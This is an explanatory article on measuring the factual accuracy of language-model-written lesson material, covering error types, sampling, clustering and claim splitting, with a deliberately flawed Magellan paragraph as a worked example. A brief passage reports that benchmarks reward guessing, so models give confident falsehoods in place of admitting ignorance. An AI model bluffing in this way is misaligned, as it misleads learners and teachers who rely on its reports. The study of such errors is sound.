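# Measuring the factual accuracy of educational content written by language models: events, dates, descriptions and relationships

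## The four kinds of claim and a study that counted them

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, now write timelines, explanations and lesson materials for learners. To measure the factual accuracy of this material, reviewers take a sample, find the statements that could be true or false, check each against a source that can settle it, and calculate the share that are correct. Textbook reviewers have long done similar work, but they can read and correct a whole edition. A model may write new text for every learner who asks, so nobody can review all of it, and reviewers have to estimate the error rate from a sample instead.

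For example, *KnowledgeTrail* (Suh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant exploring a timeline of ancient Rome that a model had generated. The timeline listed Nero's suicide in 68, the Year of the Four Emperors and Vespasian's accession in 69, and the construction of the Colosseum in 80. In the accompanying explanations, the model wrote that Vespasian "restored stability and financial solvency to Rome" and that the peace and prosperity of his rule had made the Colosseum possible.

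Those few lines contain four kinds of claim. Vespasian becoming emperor and Rome building the Colosseum are events, and the years 69 and 80 are their dates. Financial solvency is part of a description of Vespasian's reign. The last statement claims a relationship, that the reign was a cause of the building.

Some of these claims are easier to judge than others. The Colosseum is still standing, so its existence is not in doubt. It opened in the year 80, but work began nearly a decade earlier, so whether the date is correct depends on what "construction" means. A historian might accept peace and prosperity as causes but still want to add the spoils of the Jewish War.

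Some terms are needed to talk about this precisely. A claim is a statement that can be true or false by itself. A response is one piece of output that a model generates at one request, such as a paragraph, and it may hold many claims. A reference source is the text or database against which a checker compares a claim. Errors then fall into four types:

- An occurrence error presents an event, work or discovery that never existed or happened. KnowledgeTrail's timeline for one participant included a 2002 publication called *Disability Theory: From Margin to Mainstream*. No such work exists.
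- A date error gives a real event the wrong time, at the precision the text states. Another timeline put the launch of PlayStation VR, a virtual reality headset, in 2020. Sony launched it in 2016.
- A description error is a false statement about one event: who, where, what or how many. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a DeepSeek model about Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, it placed the work at Harvard. Kalai wrote it at Carnegie Mellon.
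- A relationship error is a false statement about how two or more events are connected, whether by order, cause, influence or comparison. Had the model written that the opening of the Colosseum helped Vespasian to the throne, both events would be real and the claim would still be impossible, since Vespasian died in 79.

### True of the world, or faithful to a text

A checker must first decide what the text should agree with. A lesson on Rome that a model writes from a prompt with no source text should agree with what happened, while a summary of chapter 4 of a set textbook should agree with the chapter, including any mistakes in it. The checker is therefore measuring truth in the lesson and faithfulness to a source in the summary, and a sentence can have either one without the other.

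In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a supplied document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but unfaithful to the document. In another example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Games. That answer is consistent with the training data but was false by late 2024. Bang and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for departures from the input or the training data, and use "factuality" for truth. Many other researchers call any false statement a hallucination, so a published "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

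Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the two tests exactly in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual-correctness test if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts, or one that is specific enough to check and turns out to be untrue. An answer that contradicts the reference fails both tests, and so does a right answer with a false detail added. The tests disagree about a right answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if the reference contains only "the Colosseum opened in 80" and the model writes that it opened in 80 under the emperor Titus, the answer passes the factual-correctness test because the added detail is true, but it fails the faithfulness test.

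Valjakka and colleagues found this complication to be very common with short references. They collected 900 answers from three small models to questions in standard test sets and had people label each answer for factual correctness. The annotators started with the reference answer and could consult outside sources when it did not settle a claim. The researchers then gave the same answers to several LLM judges, which are language models used to decide whether a claim or an answer is correct.

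The most extreme result came from GPT-5.4, which judged the same 300 answers by the model Mistral-7B with two different prompts. The human annotator had accepted 147 of the answers. With a prompt that described the faithfulness test, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of those 147 and accepted no false answers. With a prompt that described factual correctness, it wrongly rejected only 40 but accepted 17 false answers. The gap is presumably near its widest here because the references in these test sets are very short. A full encyclopedia article would support more of the true details.

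Models also differ in which of the two they do well. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on keeping to a supplied document and on answering factual questions from memory. GPT-5 mini scored 58.3% on the first and 16.0% on the second, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The team chose the memory questions for their difficulty, so the 16.0% doesn't estimate how often an ordinary lesson is right. Still, a teacher who has seen a model summarise a textbook chapter well knows little about how accurate its timelines would be without one.

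### Why a fluent sentence can be false

A language model learns to write from regularities in a large body of text, and the wording of a historical sentence is far more regular than its facts. Thousands of sentences have the form "[person] published [work] in [year]", but the form doesn't indicate whether the year should be 1874 or 1876.

Kalai's group illustrates the argument with birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then after that first stage of training a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score. Kalai and colleagues think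 this is why confident falsehoods persist after the later training.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model may have the relevant fact and still answer wrongly because it follows a stronger association. One example describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may pick Einstein because his name and special relativity occur together so often in the training text. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, the error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight model configurations. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately. A correct answer to a direct question therefore does not guarantee that a model will state the same fact correctly in a longer explanation.

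### What KnowledgeTrail counted

Suh and colleagues' study is convenient to work through because it gives an accuracy figure for each of the four kinds of claim, all from the same set of sessions. They studied KnowledgeTrail, a web tool that builds timelines with OpenAI's GPT-4. A user types a topic and, optionally, a context such as "World War II". The model returns a few events, each with a name, a year and a category, and the tool places them on a canvas. The user can then ask for more events, a description of any event, or a paragraph on how two or more selected events are related.

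The tool's instructions to the model may contribute to the errors. They require the exact year of every event, in four digits, with a minus sign for years BC. They give the model no way to answer "about 70" or to omit a year it cannot supply, so they in effect require a guess when the date is uncertain.

The study had twelve participants, aged 22 to 44, who had all used ChatGPT for learning. Each used KnowledgeTrail to explore one assigned topic, either the Roman Empire or the Age of Exploration, and one topic of their own choice, such as mycology, metaphysics, thermodynamics or female world leaders. For comparison, they explored the other of the two assigned topics in ChatGPT. The researchers asked them to imagine they were preparing a group presentation and to think aloud as they worked. Sessions lasted an hour and a half.

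KnowledgeTrail can show links to sources, but the researchers switched this feature off for the main study, because in pilot sessions the work of verification had got in the way of exploring. Participants therefore saw the generated text without citations, and the researchers analysed its accuracy afterwards. They reported these results:

| What the study checked | Accurate, out of all generated | Accuracy as reported |
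| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the event happened | 415 of 424 | 98.3% |
| Whether its year was right | 416 of 424 | 98.1% |
| Descriptions of events | 48 of 48 | 100% |
| Relationship paragraphs | 52 of 61 | 87.0% |

The percentages are averages over sessions, so some do not match the counts beside them. The relationship paragraphs did worst by both measures.

In an earlier version of the paper, with eight participants, 239 of 248 events were real, 243 of 248 years were right, and 28 of 28 descriptions and 31 of 39 relationship paragraphs were correct. The number of events that never happened is nine in both versions. If the larger set of events includes the smaller, as it appears to, the 176 added events all happened. The errors may therefore have been concentrated in a few sessions or topics rather than spread evenly.

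I would give these figures little weight, as I would those from any study built this way, because of the study's purpose.

 

Suh and colleagues wanted to learn how people explore a subject when the timeline grows as they ask questions. They planned to use questionnaires, recordings and interviews. They reported accuracy as a side analysis, in one sentence of the results and two appendix tables, and they say little about who checked the content or what it was checked against.

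One of the printed examples suggests that this matters. The model wrote that the First Peloponnesian War helped to strengthen Athens before the building of the Parthenon. According to the explanation of the error, the Peloponnesian War came later, in 431 BC, and ended in a Spartan victory. But that is a different war from the First Peloponnesian War, which began around 460 BC, before work on the Parthenon started. The generated sentence may still have other faults.

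The rows of the table also count different things. An event on the timeline is a short name and a year, while a description could run to 3,000 characters and contain dozens of claims. Forty-eight descriptions without an error would be an impressive result if someone checked every claim, but a much weaker one if someone only read them through and noticed nothing wrong.

GPT-4 is also an old model, released in March 2023, so the figures illustrate a method and do not describe current systems. Later work reports much lower error rates. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, or about 0.1%. The comparison is loose because many tutoring messages are hints or questions ("Can you show me how you got that answer?") that contain few factual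 claims, whereas every event on a timeline includes at least the claim that something happened and when. Some of the difference must come from the kind of text, but the two studies don't show how much.

Anyone who wants a figure for their own material therefore has to settle several things, in order, before counting anything. The 424 events are whatever twelve adults happened to ask for, so the first step is to draw a sample that resembles what students will read. Next, someone needs to decide what counts as one item and how to classify a paragraph that gets the events right but the connection between them wrong. The checking is then quick for the launch of a headset and slow for the causes of a Roman building programme, and it depends on the sources and the person using them. Even with a carefully obtained rate of 98% or 87%, a teacher still has to work out what the remaining errors would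 do to a student who believed them, and whether to hand the material out.

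## Deciding what to sample

A reviewer measures an error rate by checking a sample from a larger body of text, which statisticians call the population. The rate applies only to that population, so whoever publishes it should state what the population is, for example "timelines and explanations that the September version of model X writes in English through our history app when pupils aged 12 to 14 ask about this year's syllabus".

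Measured accuracy depends on both the model and its instructions. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on well-known rivers and found that Wikipedia supported 74% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 58% of those by a small Llama model from Meta. A provider can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the version needs to be recorded. In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia articles. With one version of the prompt, telling the model to draft a fact sheet first cut the share of claims that could not be verified from 5.8% to 2.9%.

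The error rate also depends on the learners. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked the feedback GPT-4 wrote for 70 students who sat a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. Of 2,389 feedback messages, 167 (7.0%) contained at least one error. The rate was about 11% when the student had answered wrongly and under 3% when the answer was right. If those rates held, the same system and exam would produce errors in about 4% of messages for a class that got 80% of its answers right, and about 9% for a class that got 20% right.

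Herklotz and colleagues give a good example of how to state a population. They report the dated model version (GPT-4-0613), the platform's standing instructions to the model, the language (German) and the students' background (mostly first-term sociology majors). They also explain that the model received the lecturers' correct solutions along with each answer, so readers can tell that the 7% does not cover lessons that a model writes without being given a solution.

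### Who chooses the topics

Logs of real use come closest to what learners read, but they over-represent the topics people happened to ask about. A few heavy users can supply most of the requests, and a class that has just received an essay title may send thirty versions of one question. The logs will not include subjects the class reaches next term.

With a fixed list of prompts, a reviewer can put the same questions to every new version of a model. But the list over-represents the topics its writer thought of and, usually, questions with short, agreed answers. Saeed and Razniewski tried to avoid this by letting the model find its own topics. They began with one article, on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and had GPT-5-mini write about the subjects it linked to, then the subjects those articles linked to, until they had about a million articles. Wikipedia covered only 57% of a random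 sample of 1,000 of these subjects, so a list compiled from Wikipedia would have missed the rest. However, when two other models started from the same article, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three collections. The method therefore produces different subjects for each model, and they aren't chosen to match a syllabus.

Experts can instead pick topics on which they expect a model to fail. This is useful to test designers because, according to *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the leading models increasingly give the same standard answers to common factual questions, so those questions no longer distinguish between them. A set of hard topics can also show what to warn teachers about, but it over-represents failure by design, so its error rate would greatly overstate the errors in an ordinary lesson. The main sample should probably come from logs or the syllabus, with results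 for the hard topics reported separately.

The researchers strongly influenced which events ended up among KnowledgeTrail's 424, although the events look like logged use. The two assigned topics, Rome and the Age of Exploration, are among the best-documented subjects in history. When participants could choose their own topic, several picked from a list that the researchers supplied, which included the world wars and the Renaissance. Asking participants to find "significant and interesting events" also favours famous ones.

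GPT-4 then narrowed the choice again by picking which four to eight events appeared for each request. A model asked for significant events in Roman history tends to name those mentioned most often in its training text, which are also the ones it is most likely to get right.

Some participants chose less common topics of their own, and none of the three errors that Suh and colleagues print concerns Rome or the Age of Exploration. Three examples are very few, and they report no rates by topic. Still, I would expect accuracy to be lower than 98% on a topic such as the history of the students' own town.

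### Common and rare topics

The remedy is stratified sampling, which divides the topics into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by how much each group matters in the population. For factual accuracy, the most important grouping is by how much people have written about a topic.

Braslavski and colleagues took 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models from Wikipedia and sorted them into three tiers by how often people had viewed their English pages in 2024. Each tier accounts for a third of the views, so the top tier contains only 81 of about 41,000 rivers, among them the Yangtze and the Jordan. GPT-5 wrote about each subject from memory. Another language model split the answers into single statements and looked for support in the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the share of statements for which it found support.

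| Tier by page views | Rivers | Natural disasters | Car models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most viewed | 74% | 88% | 77% |
| Middle | 63% | 85% | 72% |
| Least viewed | 50% | 63% | 63% |

The overall score for disasters was 66%, because 888 of the 1,000 disasters came from the least-viewed tier. If each tier counts for a third, in line with what people read, the same results give about 79%. The first figure describes a disaster picked at random from the researchers' list, and the second comes closer to describing one that a reader would look up. Publishing either figure without naming the population could mislead readers by 13 points.

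Some of the drop between tiers may come from how the statements were checked. A statement counts as unsupported if the page omits it, and pages on obscure subjects tend to be short. Saeed and Razniewski separated claims that their sources contradicted from unverifiable claims, which the sources neither supported nor contradicted. They used the number of links from the starting article as a rough measure of obscurity. One link away, the sources supported 94% of GPT-5-mini's claims, contradicted 2% and left 4% unverifiable. Six links away, the figures were 56%, 1% and 43%.

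They conclude that the model asserts no more falsehoods on obscure subjects and that the checker just lacks evidence about them. The counts don't establish this, because no source will contradict an invented detail about a minor engineer. An unknown part of the 43% may therefore be false.

Questions with a definite answer give better evidence. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could say who wrote academic papers. Even the most obscure paper normally carries its authors' names, so a lack of sources is much less of a problem here. False answers were less common for papers with more citations, across models and disciplines. Braslavski's group also compared GPT-5's answers about river lengths with Wikidata, a public database. The typical error (root mean square) was 51 km for the most-viewed rivers and 99 km for the least-viewed, even though the popular rivers are generally longer.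 Current models therefore seem to be less accurate on rare topics, but it is hard to tell from any one study by how much.

*PhantomBench* (2026) also gets around the shortage of sources, by asking about concepts that do not exist. Any description of an invented concept is false, so checking it needs no source, and models behaved much the same way on invented concepts as on rare ones. A reviewer of history material could similarly include a few made-up treaties.

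No single number measures how much people have written about a topic. Page views measure reading, while an article's length and the number of links to it are closer to measures of writing, and these can give different results. Page views can also differ between languages. For natural disasters, English and Chinese page views had a correlation of only 0.16, so an earthquake that few English speakers look up may be commonly taught in China. The measure should suit the learners named in the population.

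Rare topics also cause practical problems. Braslavski and colleagues left out very short Wikipedia pages because they contained too little to check against, which removed some of the most obscure subjects. Names also repeat more often among rare topics. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, so a prompt about one of them has to specify which.

### Region, period and kind of claim

It helps to sample topics from several regions, partly because reference sources cover some regions better than others. In *LLMpedia*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 wrote about the US civil rights movement and about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Sources contradicted 2.3% of its claims on each topic, but 17.4% of the claims about the civil rights movement and 24.8% of those about Dutch colonisation could not be verified. A sample of only American history would not have shown this difference.

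It is less clear whether region affects accuracy itself. GPT-5 scored lower on European rivers than on African ones and higher on African disasters than on American ones, but only 18 of the disasters were African, and neither comparison controls for popularity. Period matters because recent events may fall after the end of a model's training data, and the exact year of ancient events is often disputed.

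The sample also needs enough of each kind of claim. KnowledgeTrail produced 424 events but only 61 relationship paragraphs. Two more errors would lower the pooled rate (correct items divided by all items) by about half a percentage point for events and by more than three points for relationships.

Ordinary chat logs might contain even fewer explicit questions about relationships. Among ten participants with complete records, eight used connections between events in KnowledgeTrail, which has a button for generating them. Only two did so in ChatGPT, and both had used KnowledgeTrail first. A reviewer who samples claims in proportion to their frequency in the log would then have the least evidence about relationships, the least accurate kind of claim in KnowledgeTrail. *FactNet* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a later model, GPT-4o, which made errors most often on dates and relational facts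 when answering single questions in English.

A quota can ensure that the sample includes enough claims of each kind at each level of documentation. With three levels of documentation and four kinds of claim, there are 12 combinations. Sampling 50 claims from each gives 600, which a small team could check. Adding four regions and three periods as full strata would raise the total to 7,200. A more realistic plan is to spread the topics over regions and periods without reporting a separate accuracy rate for each.

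### Why 424 events are not 424 pieces of evidence

The faulty messages in the Munich exam were spread unevenly across its 38 tasks, each of which had about 63 feedback messages. GPT-4 made no errors on 13 tasks and between one and five on most of the others, but two tasks had more than 30 faulty messages each.

In one of those two tasks, the exam had introduced a new table one question earlier, but GPT-4 kept using the old data. It gave the wrong quartiles in 34 messages, almost half of the messages on that task. In the other, a yes/no variable recorded whether a household had children, and 30 times GPT-4 treated it as the number of children.

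A reviewer who picked five of the 38 tasks at random and read every message on them, more than 300 in all, would have missed both bad tasks three times out of four and reported too low an error rate. Errors cluster within a topic, session or response, so each further item from the same cluster adds less information than an independent one would.

The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

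Here m is the number of items per cluster and r is the correlation between items in the same cluster. If r is 0, you can't use an error in one item to predict errors in the others. If r is 1, all the items in a cluster are right or wrong together, so checking one is enough. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would provide about the same information.

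KnowledgeTrail's 424 events came from 12 people, so m is about 35.3. Suh and colleagues do not report r. If r were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 34.3 × 0.05, or about 2.7, and the 424 events would be equivalent to about 156 independent ones. If r were 0.2, they would be equivalent to only 54. The formula assumes clusters of equal size, and uneven clusters usually reduce the effective sample size further. The confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the sample, should use the effective sample size instead of 424.

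The Munich counts suggest that 0.2 is not too pessimistic. Herklotz and colleagues do not give r either, but the spread of errors over their tasks implies a value of very roughly 0.2. The design effect is then about 13, and the 2,389 messages provide about as much information on feedback for introductory statistics tasks in general as 180 independent messages would. The population matters here too. For someone who only wants to know how GPT-4 did on this exam, the sample already includes all 38 tasks, so differences between them do not reduce the precision of the estimate.

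The easiest way to improve the sample is to check fewer items per cluster and include more clusters. Checking four events from each of 106 people would still mean checking 424 events, but with r at 0.05 they would give about as much precision as 369 independent events. KnowledgeTrail's events are also clustered by topic and by request, since GPT-4 wrote several at a time. A reviewer should therefore record the person, topic and request for every item.

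### Generating the same thing twice

A model normally picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a correct paragraph one time and a false one the next. In the Munich exam, for example, students who all gave the same correct answer to a multiple-choice question received noticeably different feedback. One message only confirmed the choices, another also explained why the remaining option was wrong, and a third added definitions. Almost half of the messages for the task with the wrong quartiles were faulty, so a reviewer who read just one could easily have judged the task sound. The students' answers to that task varied, though, so the messages did not all come from the same prompt.

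Running the same prompt repeatedly is a poor way to enlarge a sample, because its outputs tend to be similar. If their correlation were 0.3, five outputs from each of 40 prompts would give about as much information as 91 independent outputs, while one output from each of 200 prompts could give as much as 200. It is better to run most prompts once and a small subset several times, perhaps five each, to see how stable the answers are.

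The right amount of repetition also depends on how the material reaches students. If a teacher generates one worksheet and copies it for the class, that worksheet needs checking. If thirty pupils each generate their own, some may get an error that the teacher never saw. The model's settings should also match the ones used with students. Saeed and Razniewski set the randomness to zero and generated each article once, which helps others reproduce the work but may differ from what a learner's app does.

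### What a text-only sample leaves out

When a user asked KnowledgeTrail to explain a topic, the tool also used DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, to draw a sketch to go with the explanation. The accuracy table doesn't cover these sketches or the one- or two-sentence summaries that appeared when a user hovered over an event. It also omits the follow-up questions that the tool suggested, although a question can easily contain a false assumption.

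In August 2026, a middle school in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its students a bound agenda with serious errors in its pictures. *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use to Make Such a Ridiculous Map?* (Novak, 2026) describes a map of the United States with Kentucky labelled "Venecky" and Illinois "Vitoiis", a nonsensical periodic table, and an extra planet called Marc. Nobody has publicly identified the tool used to make them. A parent spotted the errors, according to *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* (Schanie). Records later showed that the school had designed the agenda itself (Schanie, *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda*).

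Novak then asked four chatbots for a labelled map. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude produced accurate ones, while Google's Gemini put a state called "Nontana" next to Montana. One attempt each is too few to rank the chatbots. But Gemini could almost certainly have listed the fifty states correctly in a sentence, so a teacher could not have predicted the map's error from a high score for Gemini's text. If students will see maps, diagrams or sketches, these need their own stratum and a checker who looks at the finished page.

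## Splitting text into claims and classifying errors

Reviewers mostly sample paragraphs, and a paragraph can describe a treaty correctly but give the wrong date for it. So before checking anything, reviewers split each response into atomic claims, each stating a single proposition. They also label each claim by type so that they can report the error rate for dates, for example, as well as the overall rate.

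*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces the method to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023 and used to score model-written biographies against Wikipedia. Braslavski and colleagues later did much the same for rivers and disasters. Many later tools use the same method and differ mainly in how they write the statements.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Liu and colleagues wrote detailed splitting instructions for a language model, and most of them work just as well for a person:

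1. Separate the propositions. "Magellan left Spain in 1518 with five ships" contains an event, a date and a number, so it becomes three claims. Keep a list together if its parts make no sense alone: "Spain and Portugal signed a treaty with each other" is one claim.
2. Replace pronouns and other words that depend on the surrounding text. "He" becomes "Magellan", "the following year" becomes "1522", and "a larger fleet" needs a note of what it was larger than.
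3. Keep the qualifiers, meaning times, places, conditions and words such as "not", "may" and "about". Dropping "may" from "may have died of scurvy" creates an overstatement that the model never wrote.
4. Set aside opinion, advice and signposting such as "Here is a summary", but keep any fact mixed in with them. An opinion that the text attributes to someone is still a claim, because that person either expressed it or didn't.

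Whoever does the splitting shouldn't correct anything. If the text has the wrong year, so must the claim.

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind a model might write for a history class, with some errors put in on purpose:

> In 1518 Ferdinand Magellan left Spain with five ships. He sailed west for the Spice Islands because Portugal controlled the eastern route. Magellan was an inspiring leader, but he died in the Philippines in 1521. Juan Sebastián Elcano brought one ship home the following year with about 200 men. Elcano described the voyage in his book *The World Made Round* (1524). The expedition's return led Spain and Portugal to sign the Treaty of Tordesillas. Trace the route on a map.

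It splits into 15 claims:

| No. | Claim | Type | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Magellan led a fleet out of Spain. | Occurrence | Correct |
| 2 | Magellan's fleet left Spain in 1518. | Date | Wrong: 1519 |
| 3 | Magellan's fleet had five ships. | Description | Correct |
| 4 | Magellan sailed west for the Spice Islands. | Description | Correct |
| 5 | Portugal controlled the eastern route to the Spice Islands when Magellan sailed. | Description | Correct |
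| 6 | Magellan sailed west because Portugal controlled the eastern route. | Relationship | Correct |
| 7 | Magellan died in the Philippines. | Description | Correct |
| 8 | Magellan died in 1521. | Date | Correct |
| 9 | Elcano brought one of Magellan's ships back to Spain. | Occurrence | Correct |
| 10 | Elcano reached Spain in 1522. | Date | Correct |
| 11 | About 200 men returned with Elcano. | Description | Wrong: 18 |
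| 12 | Elcano wrote a book called *The World Made Round*. | Occurrence | Wrong: no such book |
| 13 | Elcano's book appeared in 1524. | Date | Not judged |
| 14 | Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. | Occurrence | Correct |
| 15 | The expedition's return led Spain and Portugal to sign the Treaty of Tordesillas. | Relationship | Wrong: they signed it in 1494 |

The list excludes the praise for Magellan's leadership and the instruction about the map. It also excludes "Magellan died", which the paragraph implies, because that is true of anyone alive in 1519. Including such claims raises the accuracy rate without measuring anything.

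### Splitting too finely, or not finely enough

A careless reviewer might split the sentence about the treaty into "The expedition returned" and "Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas". Both claims are true, but they omit the false statement that one event led to the other, which is the paragraph's only relationship error. The reviewer can catch this error by also writing the causal link as a separate claim that names both events.

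Too much splitting can also make a true statement look false. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An earlier tool, RefChecker, split off the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million. A checker who found a figure for another year, or one that included the overseas departments, could reject that claim even though the original sentence was true.

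The opposite mistake is to leave two facts in one claim. "Magellan left Spain in 1518 with five ships" is false as a whole, but it is unclear whether to classify it as a date error or a description error. Marking it wrong also gives no credit for the correct number of ships. A hurried checker may even confirm the number of ships and miss the wrong year.

Single facts seem to be easier to judge than whole sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, graded the same material. They agreed on 89% to 92% of atomic claims but only 82% to 85% of whole sentences, depending on which model had written the text.

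The choice of unit also changes the score. In the Magellan paragraph, 10 of the 14 judged claims are correct (71%), but only two of the six sentences that contain claims are free of errors. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote biographies for Bouchard and colleagues, Wikipedia supported 72% of its claims and 46% of its sentences. Responses in their study had about five claims per sentence. If errors were independent, a sentence with five claims, each with a 72% chance of being right, would be fully correct only about 20% of the time. The observed 46% suggests that errors cluster within sentences, though short sentences or a more lenient judge could explain some of the gap.

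### How well models do the splitting

Splitting by hand is slow, so most researchers have a language model do it. Bouchard and colleagues tested how reliable this is. Two of them read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had split from 15 responses. They judged that 409 were faithful to the response and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense, and they found three claims that the model had missed.

This is a very good result, but the responses were biographies and facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. These texts contain many separate facts and probably few chains of cause and effect. The two readers also had no criterion for judging whether claims had been split too finely, so they would have counted a lost causal link against the model only if they thought of it as a missing claim. Before relying on a model to split history explanations, a reviewer should check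 a few dozen causal sentences by hand.

TriQua is an attempt to split text finely without losing context. Liu and colleagues' model writes each fact as a core statement and attaches any limits or reasons as labelled qualifiers. The French example becomes "France has population of 64.5 million", with one qualifier for the year and another for the excluded departments. The false sentence about the treaty would become "Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas", with the expedition's return attached as the cause. A checker can then accept the core and reject the qualifier, which gives the text partial credit and locates the error precisely.

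With the study's main model, TriQua's scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore, a tool that keeps qualifiers inside full sentences. Scoring each TriQua fact as a whole instead of in parts raised the gap to 9.2 points. The differences are small, and the human scores were themselves shares of atomic facts, which probably favours any method that counts small parts.

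The tools differed far more in how many claims they found. From the same 200 GPT-4 responses on subjects such as business and virology, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore 10,686. TriQua extracted 10,032, or 15,216 if each qualifier counts separately. Two reviewers could therefore report very different numbers of claims for the same text, so a published rate should come with the splitting instructions and a worked example.

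Splitting claims does not always help an automatic checker. When Liu and colleagues gave models short claims together with the evidence, checking each claim whole worked best. The larger of two models had an F1 score (which penalises both missed errors and false alarms) of 86.2 without splitting and 85.9 after splitting with TriQua, while the smaller model scored 87.6 and 83.5. A claim was rejected if any of its parts was rejected, and the checker was sometimes too strict about the parts. A checker may therefore not need to split a one-line timeline entry to decide whether it is right, but a reviewer who wants separate rates for events and dates still has to split it.

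### What other classifications record

Researchers have also sorted factual errors in several other ways, which capture distinctions a reviewer would miss by using only the categories of occurrence, date, description and relationship.

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, used six types from an English dataset called FAVA: entity, relation, contradictory, invented, unverifiable and subjective. "Invented" is close to an occurrence error. An entity error is a wrong name, place or date, so it combines date errors with many description errors. "Relation" is easy to misread, because it refers to the word that connects two things in a sentence. "Titus began the Colosseum" contains a relation error, since Titus opened it and Vespasian began it, but here it would be a description error.

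FAVA's labels for unverifiable and subjective passages are useful because a checker limited to "right" and "wrong" has to force obscure details and opinions into one of the two. However, "unverifiable" works better as a verdict than as an error type, because it is a result of checking and can apply equally to a date or a cause.

People may also disagree about the type of an error. Ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into text in five languages and asked annotators to find and classify them. In every language, the annotators agreed less about the type of error than about whether there was one. The researchers also trained a detection model, and its score on German text fell from 65 to 45 out of 100 when it had to classify errors as well as find them. They decided that the model was too unreliable to estimate a separate rate for each type.

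The four-way scheme might do better because the type depends on what a claim is about. A reviewer can label "Magellan's fleet left Spain in 1518" as a date claim without knowing whether it is true. Labeling correct claims as well as errors also lets reviewers report what share of date claims are wrong, not just what share of errors involve dates.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) based the error categories in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* on specialists' criticisms. Scientists asked a system built on Mixtral, a small open model, about their own papers and criticised its answers. From 68 answers, the researchers derived seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures. Ten more scientists then tested the categories on their own papers.

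Omission is the most important category to add to the four-way scheme. All ten scientists found incomplete answers before they had seen the list of categories, and eight found an answer that missed the main point. In one earlier case, the system described the tests on a device but left out the main tests, which had come first. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a chronological gap and distinguish it from chronological confusion, in which events appear in the wrong order. Chronological confusion is a relationship error, but a gap does not fit the scheme because there is no false claim to label. To count omissions, a reviewer needs to list the required points before reading the text.

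The scientists also found methods credited to the wrong paper. A model could make a similar error in a history lesson by writing that Antonio Pigafetta, who kept a journal of Magellan's voyage, praised Elcano for bringing the ship home. Elcano did bring it home, but Pigafetta's account never mentions him. The four-way scheme would class both this error and a wrong number of ships as description errors, although a student who quoted the false attribution in an essay would be misrepresenting a source.

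Liu and colleagues treat an attributed statement as a claim about who said it. With that rule alone, a model could keep any false statement from being counted as an error by putting "some historians believe" in front of it. If the text presents the reported statement as true, the reviewer should list it as a second claim and check it too.

The last scheme is based on human errors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023 into 11 categories, one of them for grammar. The largest group was wrong names (57), and 24 corrections concerned dates. Others concerned the number of digits (two tons instead of 20,000), units (barrels instead of gallons) and opposites (youth employment instead of youth unemployment). In the four-way scheme, nearly all of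 these except the dates would be description errors, so a number that is slightly off would get the same label as one that is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

Reviewers of model text may not need the finer labels. Iwamoto and colleagues also examined 620 false answers from two collections of model errors and found only one that involved digits, units or a typing mistake specific to Japanese. For such errors, an ordinary description label with a note of the correct figure would probably be enough.

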